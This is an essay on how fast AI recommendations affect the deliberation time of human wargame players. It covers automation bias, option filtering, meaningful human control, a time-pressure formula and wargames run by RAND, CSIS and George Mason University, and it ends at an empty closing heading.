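# Time pressure on wargame players who receive fast AI recommendations

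## Wargames, AI advice and the clock

A wargame is a simulated conflict or crisis shaped by human players' decisions. Armed forces, governments and research institutes use wargames to train officers, test plans, and study how people decide in situations too rare or dangerous to try out. AI systems can now propose moves within seconds, which might give players more time to think or lead them to think less. No published experiment appears to have varied the speed of AI advice in a wargame with human teams, so the evidence has to come from related work: theory, games played for other purposes, timed trials of planning software, and laboratory experiments.

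### Players, turns and purposes

The modern wargame began in Prussia in the 1820s, when an officer named von Reisswitz and his son wrote instructions for playing out tactical manoeuvres as a *Kriegsspiel* (German for "wargame"). Practitioners have never agreed on a definition (Black and Darken, 2024, *Scaling Artificial Intelligence for Digital Wargaming in Support of Decision-Making*), but most definitions centre on the players' decisions. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Wargaming Handbook* (2017) rejects an older NATO definition for leaving those decisions out. The later *NATO Wargaming Handbook*, from NATO Allied Command Transformation, lists three essentials: players make decisions, they face resistance (a live enemy, scarce supplies, poor information), and they have to respond to the consequences. If an automated system makes the decisions, the activity counts as computer-assisted analysis,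 not a wargame.

Players usually sit in teams, or cells, each with its own goals. The friendly side is conventionally blue and the opposing side red. The adjudicator, a person or program, decides the results of the players' moves by professional judgement, fixed rules and tables, or a mixture of these. A facilitator keeps the teams to the timetable. In games played for research, analysts sit with the teams and take notes. NATO Allied Command Transformation advises planning for at least one or two analysts per team.

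A wargame is played in turns, each with a set time in which players must decide. *Too Much Tech Can Ruin Wargames* (Compton, Mroszczyk and Tattar, 2025) describes the usual pattern at the US Naval War College and elsewhere. The players develop courses of action, choose among them and write orders. The opposing team does the same, and the adjudicators then decide the result by argument, sometimes with the help of dice. A course of action is a proposed plan for a military problem, specific enough for others to judge whether it would work. If the goal is to relieve an island, for example, a course of action might be to send six supply ships to the southern port tonight with two escorts.

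*Back to the Basics in Wargaming* (Spahr, Mandle and Stinchfield, 2025), published in War Room, describes the schedule of Pacific Strategy, a three-day student game at the US Army War College about a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. The faculty open each turn with an intelligence report and orders from a higher headquarters. The teams then have one hour to submit a reconnaissance plan, which the faculty use to decide which additional enemy units to reveal. At the end of the turn, the students give a 30-minute briefing and hand in a map and a written concept, usually five to ten pages long. The faculty adjudicate, announce the main results at once, and deliver a detailed report 30 to 60 minutes later.

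The time a wargame turn simulates is different from the time players have to complete it. The second day of Pacific Strategy has two turns, each simulating a month of activity, and players have to complete both that day. The third day's two turns cover only 72 hours of fighting. Pressure on the players comes from the time they have at the table, whatever span the turn represents. That working time ranges from a few minutes in games with rigid rules to hours or even days in complex strategy games.

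The purpose of a wargame determines what the players' time is for. In a learning game, players practise making decisions. Admiral Nimitz said after the Second World War that the Naval War College's games had prepared the US Navy for everything in the Pacific except the kamikaze attacks. Other games test plans. In 1905 the British general J. M. Grierson ran a five-month game of a war between Germany and France. The Admiralty had expected to ship the army across the Channel in seven days with 42 vessels, but in the game only 22 were in operation by the tenth day and the crossing took 34 days. A third group of games studies how people reason. There has never been a nuclear war between states to observe, and Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, value games as a source of evidence on human judgement in such a crisis.

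### Three places for AI in a game

People have long tried to automate wargames. Bennett and Davis (1984), in *The Role of Automated War Gaming in Strategic Analysis*, described a system at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, that could automate any or all of the players. The recent advances come from large language models, AI systems that learn from large amounts of text and produce text in reply. James Moorhouse, an Australian practitioner, reports in Turn Zero's *Adapt the Doctrine, Not Just the Kit* (2026) that these models now draft scenarios, play a decent if imperfect red cell and help with adjudication. He adds that most of these uses were still only demonstrations a year or so earlier.

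An AI system can play the opponent in a wargame. CSIS's *It Is Time to Democratize Wargaming Using Generative AI* recommends this when the right people are hard to recruit, such as Chinese or Russian nationals with government ties. Cohen (2026), in *Don’t Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, doubts that a model can stand in for them, because it has no personal grudges and does not forget as people do. The objection is stronger when AI plays every role, as in the game between two nuclear-armed neighbours in League and Dawson's *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026). According to Panda and Reddie, such games provide data on language models and very little on people.

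AI can also do some or all of the adjudicator's work. In Pacific Strategy, the faculty loaded both teams' plans into a language model, which identified where the plans conflicted and recommended an outcome. The instructors still decided the large battles and corrected facts the model had invented. Moorhouse warns of plausible but wrong rulings, and in Turn Zero's *The jobs AI can't do in a wargame* (2026) he leaves the final decision to a person.

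This section is about AI advisers, systems that recommend moves to a player, who may accept, change or reject them. Some proposals are modest. Davis and Bracken (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence for Wargaming and Modeling*, want AI to help participants understand how an adversary sees the situation, and Panda and Reddie suggest an assistant that helps players think through the enemy's likely replies. Black and Darken propose a larger role for software agents, which would become the basis of decision aids, offer new courses of action and inform human decisions "at machine speed". Practice so far is closer to the modest proposals. The students in Pacific Strategy used a language model to produce their plans faster, but did most of the work by hand.

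A fast AI adjudicator or opponent mostly shortens the players' wait between turns, whereas a fast AI adviser changes what happens during the time players have to make their decisions.

### One turn with an AI adviser

Suppose the blue team in a game about a blockaded island has 60 minutes for each turn. The clock starts when the facilitator hands over the situation report. Food on the island will last nine days. A satellite image from twelve hours ago shows that enemy ships have left the waters off the southern port. A fishing crew has reported mines there, but nobody has confirmed the report.

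The team passes the report to its AI adviser. Twenty seconds later, the adviser recommends sending the supply convoy to the southern port tonight, and gives a route, a list of escorts and three reasons. The players have more than 59 minutes left to accept, change or reject the plan. The clock runs until they hand in their orders, then stops while the adjudicator works out the result. If the convoy went south, the adjudicator may rule that mines sank two ships, and the next situation report will begin by describing survivors in the water.

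In those twenty seconds, the adviser has supplied a first plan, which the players still have to check. Deliberation is the players' own work of comparing options, checking evidence and arguing with teammates before deciding. For example, one blue player asks how far a fleet could have sailed in the twelve hours since the image was taken, while another argues for the northern port. Time pressure is the amount by which the time a decision needs exceeds the time available, and the theory of fast advice expresses it as a formula. If the team needs 40 minutes to look into the mines and compare the two ports, but the game director has cut the turn to 15 because the adviser is so quick, the players are under time pressure even though the recommendation came almost at once.

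A team can trust an adviser too much or too little. Automation bias means following a machine's recommendation when it is wrong and the player could have checked it, as when blue sends the convoy south without reading the mine report it already has. Compton and colleagues see the same habit in adjudication, where players will dispute a human umpire's ruling on whether an aircraft carrier survived a missile salvo but often accept a model's ruling without question. Algorithm aversion means rejecting a machine's recommendation when it is right. For example, a team that lost two ships by following the adviser last turn might refuse the safe route it recommends this turn.

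Anchoring, or staying too close to the first answer one sees, is harder to spot. The blue players might spend half an hour on the convoy's departure time and the number of escorts, and never ask whether the northern port would be better. An observer timing the team would record a long discussion and several amendments to the plan, but neither would prove that the team had thought for itself.

Military and legal debates about AI often use a broader standard called meaningful human control, which requires that a person understand the choice, have time to judge it and be able to change the outcome. Blue's commander has this control if he can explain why the convoy should go south, has time to hear an objection and can still send the ships elsewhere. He would not have it if he received the plan ten seconds before the deadline with a button marked "approve".

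Automation bias and algorithm aversion are hard to identify in a wargame because doing so requires knowing whether the advice was right, which is seldom clear from a wargame. Results depend on chance and the adjudicator's judgement as well as the plan, so whether a convoy gets through doesn't show whether sending it was a good decision. Laboratory experiments avoid this problem by using tasks with known answers, but they lose much of what makes a game resemble a crisis.

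### Why the reasoning matters more than the move

A bad move in a wargame does very little harm by itself. The ships blue loses are simulated, and designers want players to feel free to fail. Losing them may even be the most useful event of the day, provided someone can tell how the team came to risk them.

When players choose in a hurry, a game may not reveal why they chose as they did. Panda and Reddie write that a game's value "lies not only in what players decide but in how and why". They want to learn, for example, which intelligence players discount, and whether working in a team makes people more or less aggressive. Compton and colleagues say the power of wargames lies in the conversations among players, not in the adjudicators' calculations of losses. Cohen reports that good designers treat a game as an expensive research project whose ending may matter less than the play that led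 to it. These are the views of people who design and study games, not measurements, but they are consistent with the field's working rules. NATO Allied Command Transformation requires players to explain their decisions and has analysts take notes while they deliberate.

Two blue teams might both send the convoy south and each lose two ships. The first might argue for 40 minutes, conclude that fishermen often mistake debris for mines, and decide that nine days of food left no room for delay, while the second simply reads the AI's recommendation and approves it. Their entries in the table of results would be the same. An analyst can learn from the first team how officers weigh a doubtful warning against a shortage, and can ask whether real commanders would do the same. The second team shows little more than that its players accepted the advice. Debriefing them may not reveal much more, because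 players who formed no reasons of their own can only repeat the AI's.

Players who no longer argue over a plan may also miss decisions that nobody had anticipated. According to the U.S. Army War College's *USAWC Wargame Handbook* (2015), players often discover such decisions during a game. A blue team that plans its own convoy will have to work out who has authority to order civilian crews into mined water. If the team receives a finished plan that answers or skips that question, it may never notice the question. In a learning game, the loss falls directly on the players, because they have practised approving plans instead of making them.

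The organisers also can't simply replay the turn, because people choose differently the second time. Moorhouse notes that the cost of human games normally limits a sponsor to one or two runs with a single group. He expects thousands of cheap AI runs to explore the range of outcomes first, which would leave a few human games for the branches that matter most. Time for human argument would then be scarcer and more valuable.

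How much it matters that players approve AI recommendations without scrutiny depends on the game. *AI and Wargaming* (Goodman, Risi and Lucas, 2020) describes procurement games, which repeat a tightly controlled scenario many times to measure the difference between two pieces of equipment. Most of the information from these games is in the outcomes. If the sponsor wants to know how a staff will behave with an AI adviser, quick approval is itself a finding, as long as someone has recorded what the players read before approving. Longer turns may not solve the problem. NATO Allied Command Transformation warns that players with too little time submit poorly thought-through actions, while those with too much get bored and stop paying attention.

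## How fast recommendations can shorten deliberation

A turn is too short if it gives players less time than the decision needs, and a fast AI adviser can change both the time needed and the time allowed. Theory can distinguish the ways this might reduce players' thinking time, but measuring the reduction requires experiments.

### Measuring the shortfall

Ordóñez, Benson and Pittarello (2015), in *Time-pressure perception and decision making*, compared three formulas for the pressure people expect to feel. Participants read how long a task would take and how long they would have, then rated the pressure. The relative difference model fitted their ratings best, both for the group and for individuals. A relative difference can be written as the time shortfall divided by the time required:

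time pressure = (time required − time available) ÷ time required

The result is 0 when the time available exactly covers the task, approaches 1 as the available time shrinks to nothing, and is negative when there is time to spare. Dividing by the time required makes ten missing minutes count for more in a short task than in a long one. A team with 5 minutes for a 15-minute job has a pressure of 0.67, while a team with 50 minutes for an hour's work has a pressure of 0.17. *Combining time and intensity effects assessing operator information processing load*, a study of simulated air traffic control, instead uses the ratio of time required to time available. The two measures always rank situations in the same order, so it matters little here which one is used.

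Suppose a blue team has a 20-minute turn and needs 15 minutes to write a plan for its convoy and 5 minutes to judge it. The pressure is 0. If an AI adviser instead writes three plans in 10 seconds, and the team takes 5 minutes to judge each one, the players have almost five minutes to spare. But if the game director then cuts the turn to 5 minutes, the pressure rises to 0.67. The table adds two variations on this example.

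| What the team does | Time required | Length of turn | Time pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes and judges its own plan | 20 min | 20 min | 0 |
| Judges three AI plans | 15 min 10 s | 20 min | −0.32 |
| Judges three AI plans | 15 min 10 s | 5 min | 0.67 |
| Judges one AI plan | 5 min 10 s | 5 min | 0.03 |
| Judges six AI plans | 30 min 10 s | 20 min | 0.34 |

The pressure comes from the shorter turn and the number of plans to judge, while the AI's ten seconds hardly matter in any row. A faster AI relieves pressure if the turn stays the same length, since a slower adviser that took five minutes over the same three plans would use up all the spare time in the 20-minute turn. Players almost have enough time to judge one plan in the 5-minute turn, but six plans are too many even for the original 20 minutes.

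Real players may feel hurried even when the formula gives them time to spare. Drawing on earlier work by Ordóñez and Benson, *How searching under time pressure impacts clinical decision making* distinguishes a time constraint, which is any deadline, from time pressure, which is the stress of coping with one. In *Should Intelligence Tests Be Speeded or Unspeeded?*, people solved visual reasoning puzzles under a mild time limit that gave virtually everyone enough time. They still rushed, finishing with half the time unused on average, and lost accuracy. In *Perceived time pressure and the Iowa Gambling Task (2008)*, participants who were told that the time was usually too short did worse at a card game than those who were told it was enough. A facilitator could therefore create pressure by calling a turn "tight", even without shortening it.

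*The effects of time pressure on managerial decision making* (Maule and Summers, 2016) reviews laboratory studies in which hurried people sped up, ignored less important information, disregarded the deadline or fell back on habit. Maule and Summers's own survey of 220 people, most of them experienced managers, found six such strategies. A blue team that copes by ignoring information might read the island's food figures and skip the fishermen's report of mines.

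### Where the minutes go

Most simply, players can lose time to deliberate because someone gives them less of it. *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* (Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini, 2026) distinguishes inherent from induced scarcity of time. Scarcity is inherent in a nuclear attack, for example, because a missile usually reaches its target in less than 30 minutes and no commander can extend that. It is induced when superiors expect people to keep pace with a machine.

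Their example of induced scarcity is Israel's use of AI to propose bombing targets in Gaza, as reported by the magazines +972 and Local Call. Anonymous sources said that output had risen from 50 targets a year to 100 a day, that superiors judged staff by the number of targets, and that checks on people marked by a system called Lavender took about 20 seconds. But Rautenbach (2025), in *Play to prevent*, calls the testimony largely unverified. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, think that the reports that operators had only seconds were probably wrong, and that Lavender's use reflected the confidence levels commanders were willing to accept.

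A wargame can create the same time pressure without any such controversy. If the AI now delivers plans immediately and the director cuts the turn from 20 minutes to 5, the director alone has created the shortage of time and can reverse it.

Players may also hurry because their opponents have AI, even if nobody orders them to. Amoroso and colleagues describe a competition in which armed forces cut their own deliberation for fear of falling behind faster rivals. Whether this happens in a wargame depends on the rules. If both teams' orders take effect at the end of the same 20-minute turn, red gains only 18 minutes to reconsider by finishing in two. In a game that runs continuously, red might close the southern port after 12 minutes. Blue needs 20 minutes to decide, so its pressure is now 0.4. Blue may then turn to its own AI adviser and put red under pressure in return.

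Having more plans to read can shorten deliberation even when the turn stays the same length. When an AI can write a plan in seconds, asking for five more adds almost no delay, but someone still has to read them. In the Gaza reports, faster target generation moved the bottleneck to the people who reviewed the targets.

Checking can also cancel the time that AI saves. Amoroso and colleagues consider a proposal to use AI in nuclear early warning, where faster detection of a launch might give leaders longer to respond. They doubt it for three reasons:

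- A high accuracy rate across many tests doesn't establish that this particular alarm is real.
- Machine-learning systems sometimes make mistakes that a person looking at the same data would not.
- Their workings are often opaque, so finding out why the alarm went off takes still more time.

A false alarm could start a nuclear war, so leaders would have to check for one, and checking could use up all the time they had gained. This argument is sound but incomplete, because it includes no measurement of how long the checks would take. In the convoy example, if each plan took 8 minutes to judge instead of 5, the player could no longer judge all three AI plans in a 20-minute turn.

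The figure of 5 minutes also depends on what the players already know. A team that writes its own plan learns along the way how deep the southern port is and how far the escorts can sail, so it can judge the result quickly. A team that receives finished plans might need ten minutes of study first. Judging all three would then take just over 25 minutes, and the pressure in the full 20-minute turn would be 0.21. Players can avoid that pressure by skipping the study, but then they will finish on time without understanding the problem. *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints (2026)* accordingly treats when people get a language model's help as a separate question from how much time they have.

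People who leave work to a machine for months or years may lose the ability to do it themselves. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, describe the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. Ice disrupted the aircraft's speed readings, the autopilot shut off, and the crew made choices that stalled the plane. The accident raised concerns that automation had eroded pilots' skills, although a confusing flood of alerts also played a part. Rautenbach lists this loss of skill and compressed decision time among the factors that could worsen biases when AI advises on nuclear decisions. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* makes the general point that systems which lighten mental work also encourage people to hand over their judgement. Officers won't forget how to plan during a one-day wargame, but a team could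 stop studying the map.

### The triage trap

An AI system can also narrow a decision before the players begin to deliberate. *The Triage Trap* (Talbert, 2026) describes a pattern in which AI determines which options reach a commander. Talbert, a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist, distinguishes this from automation bias, in which a commander sees several plausible targets and picks the wrong one because the system recommended it. In the triage trap, the commander never sees the other targets and can only approve or refuse the one on the screen.

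In the blockade game, a blue player with automation bias might see plans for both ports and choose the southern one because the adviser ranked it first. If the adviser instead discarded the northern port early and presented three versions of the southern route, the player could examine all three carefully and still never consider the better port. Comparing three plans might even make the player feel that the choice had been thorough.

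Scepticism helps a player who has an alternative in view much more than one who doesn't. Talbert therefore wants military doctrine to specify when a system must show competing explanations, alternative targets or its own uncertainty, in addition to safeguards at the moment of approval, such as a one-sentence rationale.

Talbert gives an example from a training exercise in which he played on the red team, which was using AI to follow people through a hotel's surveillance cameras. A blue role-player in a simple disguise left by a side exit with a lowered head, and the system gave that camera's feed a lower priority because better matches had appeared elsewhere. After another sensor suggested that the person had left, an analyst rewound the footage and recognised the role-player's uneven walk. Talbert offers this single anecdote only as an illustration, but it shows that correcting the error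 required a reason to doubt the system, access to the original footage and time to watch it.

The idea has some support in psychology. Amoroso and colleagues cite Daniel Kahneman's finding that people build the best story they can from the information in front of them and neglect what is missing. Human staffs also filter options, and an officer who briefs a commander on three courses of action has usually rejected several others. But the commander can ask what the others were and why the officer rejected them. A player can do the same with an AI adviser only if the system records the options it dropped.

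A longer turn won't by itself make players look for new plans, because a team can spend an hour on the ones it already has. A short turn makes matters worse by leaving no time to look.

### Authority without control

Lawyers and ethicists have mostly discussed human control in connection with autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action. Amoroso and colleagues argue that human authority can become a formality even with systems that only give advice, which seem safer because a person still has the final say.

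They argue that one essential role of the person is to act as a fail-safe, catching the machine's mistakes before they cause harm. This requires time to check, enough mental freedom to take contrary evidence seriously, and some understanding of how the machine reached its conclusion. Time pressure removes the chance to check, automation bias and anchoring bias the person towards the machine's answer, and opacity hides how the machine reached it. As a result, the person still approves the order, but their approval no longer protects anyone from the machine's mistakes.

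Career incentives can also shorten deliberation. An officer who overrides the machine and is wrong will take the blame, while one who follows bad advice can blame the machine.

Amoroso and colleagues therefore want to extend the requirement of meaningful human control from autonomous weapons to AI advice. Decision-makers would need to be able to assess whether the system had read the situation correctly, make an informed judgement of its recommendation, consider the likely effects of acting on it, and filter out what they did not trust. To achieve this, they propose interfaces that slow down high-stakes decisions, clear responsibilities along the chain of command, and training in scepticism. Ideally, a treaty would make these binding, with national military manuals as the fallback.

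It is hard to dispute that people can't act as a fail-safe when they have no time to check recommendations. The evidence that military staff lose this ability in practice is weaker, because it comes from general psychology and the contested testimony from Gaza. *From 911 to Hospital (2026)*, on AI in emergency medicine, cites studies in which people with enough time after receiving AI advice evaluated it better and followed it less blindly. However, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin found that 236 West Point cadets were less prone to misplaced trust or distrust than comparable members of the public, which suggests that training can offer some protection.

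### The case for speed

Slow decisions can also harm people. While a commander in the blockade game spends three days comparing ports, the island uses up a third of its food. Despite his warnings, Talbert accepts that in a war between major powers "slow can be dead". Deadlines can also improve some decisions. Maule and Summers cite experiments in which time pressure made people less sensitive to trivial changes in the wording of a problem, and others in which it helped them stop procrastinating.

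AI can also take over some of the work of assembling information, which could give commanders more time to decide what to do. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin report that twenty people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using a targeting system called Maven, matched the performance of a cell of more than two thousand from the 2003 Iraq war. In the war against Iran, US Central Command reportedly used Maven to get information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days. Talbert approves of US Air Force tests in which AI tools sped up targeting while drawing people's attention to the right cues.

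Much of the disagreement is about whether commanders use the time AI saves to question a plan or to approve more plans. According to Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, AI was a key part of how the United States could attack thousands of targets in a short period in the Iran war, so at least some of the saved time seems to have gone into a faster campaign. A wargame director can let players keep the saved time by deciding in advance to leave turns at their old length.

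Some defensive decisions allow no real deliberation. *ARI's Hands on the Trigger (2026)* notes that the Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot air-defence systems have had autonomous functions for decades. If a careful judgement about an incoming missile takes two minutes and the missile will hit in 15 seconds, the pressure on the crew is 0.88 with or without an AI adviser.

People can still deliberate earlier, when they decide what the system may do. In one Aegis mode, the system automatically fires at threats that meet set conditions unless a sailor stops it. The important debate is then about those conditions, and the crew can have it before any missile is in the air. A wargame could give players an unhurried turn to set such rules, followed by a fast turn in which the rules take effect.

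Talbert would similarly let machines act quickly against missiles and drone swarms, but keep human judgement slow in deliberate strikes, where escalation and legality matter most. An unidentified aircraft approaching a warship is hard to place in either category, because the crew has minutes at most and the aircraft may be an airliner.

### Patriot and the USS Vincennes

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Army Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three people. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita write that the Army had taught the crews to trust the system. Patriot had a good reputation from the 1991 Gulf War, Army guidance made its automatic mode the default, and training relied on rote drills. In some of that year's friendly-fire incidents, the system was only semi-automatic, and a person confirmed the wrong identification. Talbert argues that the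 crews failed to weigh human observations that contradicted the machine.

Patriot was likely to mistake aircraft for missiles in Iraq because it encountered far more aircraft. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* reports that the first 30 days brought 41,000 aircraft sorties and nine ballistic missile attacks that Patriot might have been expected to counter. If the system had mistaken one sortie in a thousand for a missile, it would have raised 41 false alarms, more than four for every real attack. Brookings considers automation and its speed probably sufficient on their own to have caused the Tornado shootdown. The Army introduced measures meant to put humans firmly in control, but according to Breaking Defense, Patriot shot down the F-18 after that.

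Fifteen years earlier, the cruiser USS Vincennes had shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing nearly 300 people. According to Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, the ship's Aegis system correctly identified a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew reported a descending military aircraft. The ship was fighting Iranian vessels at the time and had been warned of an attack that weekend, and an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, the USS Stark, the year before. The Navy, unlike the Army, trained its crews to put human judgement ahead of the system's output.

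Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin treat the Vincennes as a case of algorithm aversion, but the crew may have misread the display under stress rather than weighed its advice and rejected it. The 2024 account by Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita says only that the crew did not seem to recognise the information. The Stanley Center gives the opposite account, in which Aegis misidentified the airliner and the crew trusted the system too much. The 2024 account is better supported because it cites an analysis of the incident.

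If that version is right, stress and urgency do not always make people more likely to follow the machine. The Patriot crews expected their system to be right and followed it, while the Vincennes crew expected an attack and thought they saw one. Hurried wargame players might rely on whatever they believed before the advice arrived. A researcher who counted only how often players accepted the advice could mistake a hasty rejection for independent thought.

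More time might not have prevented either disaster. *Machine Failing (2024)* traces both to the way armed forces buy and develop software, including poor communication between a system's developers and its operators. No second crew had the same display and a few more minutes to study it, so the effect of time pressure in either case can't be separated from the effects of training, software and fear.

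## What wargames with human players have shown

A wargame can put several groups of people through the same crisis and change one thing between them, which is impossible with a real incident like the Vincennes shootdown. In most published wargames about AI, the AI controls weapons or plays the enemy instead of advising players, and few of the games make this kind of comparison. They still offer some evidence of how people with limited time deal with a machine that responds almost instantly.

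### Machine speed and escalation

RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) reports on a wargame set in a future East Asia, where China is the dominant power and the United States, Japan and South Korea are trying to balance it. Every side has AI and autonomous weapons. Yuna Huh Wong, the study's lead author, said in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020) that her team wanted to know whether decisions made at machine speed could cause equally fast escalation, a move to a more violent or dangerous level of conflict.

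Junichi Fukuda's 2020 account for the Sasakawa Peace Foundation describes the game move by move. China began by declaring that it would impose its will on the region. The United States responded with a cyberattack that cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from Laoshi, China's central AI decision-support system, but this had little effect because the carrier was so old-fashioned. Japan and the United States then held a large exercise around the Senkaku Islands with their ships' missile defences on full autonomy. China watched the exercise, then sent a single destroyer to blockade one Japanese port, as its AI had directed. The Americans could see no point in this, and the blockade failed.

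China then began unrestricted submarine operations and sank an unmanned Japanese cargo ship. When Japan and the United States sent anti-submarine forces, China shot down their unmanned aircraft. The allies decided this was unacceptable and sank a crewed Chinese submarine, causing the first deaths of the game. "It was a different game after that," Wong recalled. China fired missiles at the allied fleets around the Senkakus, the allies withdrew out of range with some casualties, and China declared victory. The American side said it would have considered attacking Chinese carriers if play had continued.

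According to RAND, players used the autonomy settings of their weapons to signal resolve. Setting a missile defence to full autonomy shows an attacker that no captain will hesitate before firing, but it also removes the captain's chance to notice that the target is an airliner.

RAND also found that the speed of autonomous systems led to escalation that nobody intended. Wong said that the machines escalated in ways the humans had not expected and could not manage. But the effect of speed is hard to pick out in Fukuda's sequence of moves, and slower machines might have led to the same crisis. Two other causes are easier to see. The Americans could not work out what a one-ship blockade meant, and attacking unmanned ships and aircraft seemed low-risk because nobody died. The allied side itself chose to sink the submarine, and only after a series of provocations.

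RAND's explanation is that escalation is less likely and mistakes do less harm when people make the decisions and machines do most of the fighting than when machines decide and people are in the line of fire. The allies were mostly in the first position and China in the second. However, the allies' caution let China choose when to escalate, so the allies could only react. Players who notice this have a reason to hand more decisions to machines, even if they would rather take their time.

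Researchers at CSIS, a think tank in Washington, objected that warnings about AI and escalation had come from literature reviews, imagined scenarios and illustrative games, and that nobody had tested them. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* (2024) describes their attempt to do so with a pair of tabletop games in early 2023. The 29 players all had at least ten years of national security experience. They made decisions for Green State, a nuclear power whose ally, Orange State, had a maritime dispute with a nuclear rival, Purple State.

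CSIS randomly assigned the players to two groups, which met in separate rooms with a facilitator. Their briefings were identical except for one intelligence estimate. One group learned how Purple's AI capabilities compared with Green's. The other knew that Purple had AI, but not how far its armed forces and leaders relied on it. Neither group knew that Purple was scripted to escalate every round.

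| Round | What Purple did | What each player chose | Difference between the groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Confronted Orange over the disputed waters | Three of 24 diplomatic, information, military and economic options | None significant |
| 2 | Struck an Orange airfield and naval base, killing four Green advisers | A military response and the part of Purple's military network to attack | None significant |
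| 3 | Struck Green's satellites, early-warning radars, bomber bases and ports | A further military response and target | More aggressive response when Purple's AI was unknown |

Players also rated the risk that their response would lead to nuclear war, and the two groups' ratings did not differ significantly in either of the last two rounds. In the first round, the groups chose options of similar average severity, but the spread differed. The group that knew about Purple's AI chose ten of the mildest signals, while the other group chose four. The group that didn't know made 60 per cent of its choices at the third of six levels of severity, compared with 36 per cent for the group that knew. CSIS interprets this as a sign that players expected a known AI system to pick up weak signals, and probed an unknown one harder.

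The aggressive response in the third round fits that interpretation. Players who did not understand Purple's AI argued that they should "escalate to de-escalate", making up for their poor intelligence with a stronger conventional attack. But this result might be due to chance. CSIS made at least six comparisons between the groups, and six independent tests at the usual 5 per cent threshold would produce at least one false positive about a quarter of the time. Players in each room also discussed the crisis together, so their choices weren't independent. The results that showed no difference are also weak, because with about 15 people in each group, CSIS could probably detect only a very large effect.

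The players' discussions have more to do with time pressure. The experienced officials who knew about Purple's AI considered attacking the part of its network that supported decisions. They hoped to slow the crisis, give people a chance to respond, and make it harder for Purple to retaliate at machine speed. Players in the other group wanted more diplomatic contact and were willing to slow military operations to make time for it. No player received AI advice, however, so the games can't show whether people given a quick recommendation would also try to gain time.

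CSIS concluded that its findings ran against the view of AI as inherently escalatory. This seems to contradict RAND, but both can be right about their own games. In RAND's game, the two sides reacted to each other, so one confusing move could provoke the next. In CSIS's game, the script had Purple attack however restrained Green was, so the researchers could see what players chose but not whether those choices would have led each side to escalate in turn.

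CSIS's conclusion also goes further than the experiment allows. Purple had AI in both groups and only the players' knowledge of it varied, so nobody faced a rival without AI. CSIS recommends that comparison for future work. Similarly, RAND ran no parallel game with the same crisis and slower weapons. Officials may well begin a crisis with the same caution whether or not they understand the other side's AI, as CSIS found, and then lose control of it when a machine makes a move they can't interpret, as in RAND's game.

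### Thirty minutes to deliberate

A game at George Mason University in Virginia came closer to testing an AI adviser. Jaffer and Jones (2024), in *Artificial Instinct*, describe how two committees of the US National Security Council handled the same crisis at the same time. Nine people, including former officials and a former ambassador, made up one committee. GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, played all nine members of the other. The game took place in December 2023. (One acknowledgement gives December 2024, but this must be a slip, since the report came out in May 2024.)

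In the scenario, the American destroyer USS Barry breaks down near the Taiwan Strait in 2026. Chinese vessels surround it and drive off a rescue helicopter with small-arms fire. Over the next two turns, Chinese forces block trade routes and gather near Kinmen and Matsu, two small Taiwanese islands. During the same turns, cyberattacks cut off Taiwan's internet and a laser disables an American satellite. A team of university staff played China and responded to each committee separately.

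Each of the three turns lasted about 40 minutes, with roughly 10 minutes for questionnaires and 30 for deliberation. In the second and third turns, the organisers introduced new facts halfway through, so the players had to reconsider in the time left. The two committees worked independently, and the human players did not have the AI's recommendations while they deliberated.

Jaffer and Jones contrast the AI's comprehensive lists with the humans' focus on a few pressing decisions. Their summary of the game gives seven decisions per turn for the human committee, and eight, eight and eleven for the AI. The lists differed more in content than in length. The humans concentrated on large moves, such as having the Navy escort merchant ships through the strait, an idea they took from the "Tanker War" with Iran in the 1980s. The AI covered evacuation, humanitarian aid, propaganda, space debris and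 international law. Many of its recommendations were too general to count as courses of action. For example, it proposed more diplomatic pressure on China, whereas the humans had the State Department warn China that the Navy would start escorting ships if the threats continued.

In the debriefing, the human players said they would have considered the AI's extra ideas, and often adopted them, if their staff or an AI copilot had suggested them. This is good evidence that AI advisers could be useful, because nine experienced people had not thought to plan for an evacuation. It is weaker evidence of what players would do during a turn, because by the debriefing they no longer had to take time away from the blockade to think about evacuation. Players considering eleven recommendations in 30 minutes would have had less than three minutes for each, and someone would still have had to turn the general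 ones into plans.

An AI adviser might also keep a team's attention on a problem that has passed. The AI committee ranked protecting American servicemembers first throughout the game, even after the destroyer was moving again. By then the humans had turned to access to Taiwan and a peaceful end to the crisis. But the record is incomplete. In the first turn, the AI ranked the goals of only four of the committee's nine members, and in the second it ranked none. The staff chose not to repeat the questions because they wanted to keep the game realistic, and in the third turn they forgot to ask for individual answers.

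China backed down in the game against the human committee but invaded Kinmen and Matsu in the game against the AI. According to the debriefings, the China team thought the humans were more willing to use force. But the human committee had decided not to defend the two islands, while the AI had recommended preparing for a rapid response there. The impression each committee gave seems to have mattered more than its actual plan.

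This is poor evidence that the humans made better decisions. Each committee played only once, Americans played the role of China, and the China team was not fully separate from the human committee's discussions. Jaffer and Jones acknowledge these problems and add that different prompts might have made the AI more or less aggressive.

In one proposed game, two human committees would play against each other and only one would have an AI copilot. This could show whether AI advice changes what people decide. It couldn't show whether speed matters, because the copilot would give its committee more ideas, more to read and an earlier start all at once. One measure from the 2023 game would be worth keeping: near the end of each turn, the organisers asked every player whether the discussion had changed their view. If players with a copilot changed their minds less often, they might be arguing less,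 or they might have had better advice from the start.

### Playing against a fast machine

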